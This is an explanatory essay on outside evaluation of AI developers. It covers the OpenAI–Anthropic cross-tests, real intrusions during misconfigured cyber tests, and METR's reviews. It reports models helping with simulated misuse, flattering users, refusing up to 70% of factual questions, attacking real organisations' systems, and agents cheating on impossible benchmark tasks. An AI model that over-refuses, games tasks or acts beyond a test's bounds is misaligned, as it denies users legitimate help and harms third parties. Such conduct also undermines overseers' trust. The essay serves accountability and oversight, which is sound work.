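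OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in each other's models when they tested them in the summer of 2025. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons, more readily than its own models did. It also found that almost every model from both companies sometimes flattered users. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes.

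Neither company had presented its own models in quite this way. A developer that cares most about avoiding wrong answers may regard frequent refusals as caution, while its competitor sees a product that won't answer. It is hard to say what the exercise changed. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the problems, but it had released GPT-5 before the two companies published their results. It also already knew about some of the problems, having withdrawn a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering users too much.

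### When the test does the damage

Evaluators sometimes cause the kind of harm they are trying to measure. To test whether a model can break into computers, someone has to give it computers to attack. If the test network is connected to the internet by mistake, the model may attack computers outside the test.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests.

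In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of bad goals, and later retreated from this. A misconfigured network explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why the model attacked it or whether it recognised that the target was real. An evaluator would need the model's written reasoning to answer those questions, as the investigators did at OpenAI.

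Models from Meta and Google also reached real companies, in tests run by or with Irregular, an AI security contractor. A contractor may not know how capable a new model is, and the developer may never inspect the contractor's network, so each can assume that the other has checked whether the test is sealed off. Whoever controls the network should have to test it before connecting a model, and the developer should withhold the model until it has seen the results. The contract should also name one person who can stop the test, because a model can do a lot of damage while the two companies decide who is responsible for stopping it.

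Outsiders had a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack. Researchers outside OpenAI made the ExploitGym benchmark, and they estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. The investigators concluded that these impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But nobody expected those researchers to supervise tens of thousands of agents at OpenAI. OpenAI decided how many to run, for how long and on which systems, so it bears most of the responsibility.

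An evaluator with access to secrets can also become a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A thief who failed to get into a large developer might still try an evaluator with a few dozen staff, and could gain more as evaluators get access to more unreleased models.

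### What might have come out anyway

Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, more than a week before the outside investigators arrived. OpenAI would probably have published a report without them, but the one it published drew partly on their work, so nobody can tell what it would have contained otherwise. We can say with confidence only that their questions led OpenAI to assemble a much fuller set of transcripts, and that the public got a second account written by people OpenAI didn't employ.

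Developers sometimes report serious failures without prompting from an evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that had lasted 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report, about two months before METR's review of another chapter appeared.

The case for outsiders is stronger where a developer had already given a wrong or incomplete answer. The best example is the correction about Opus 4's reasoning. METR asked the question, though Anthropic's own stress-testing team was reviewing the same report at the time and might have asked it later. The miscounted survey answer is a smaller example. The vulnerabilities METR found in the two companies' monitoring are also hard to dismiss, although the companies' own staff might have found some of them eventually.

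Problems that evaluators prevented are even harder to count. An evaluator may find nothing because the developer expected a review and fixed the problem first, or because the evaluator did poor work. To distinguish the two cases, the developer could keep dated drafts and let someone compare those written before and after it knew that an outsider would read them. It could also have an evaluator review a random half of its safety reports and see whether later incidents or corrections were more common in the rest, though with only a few major reports a year this would take a long time to show anything.
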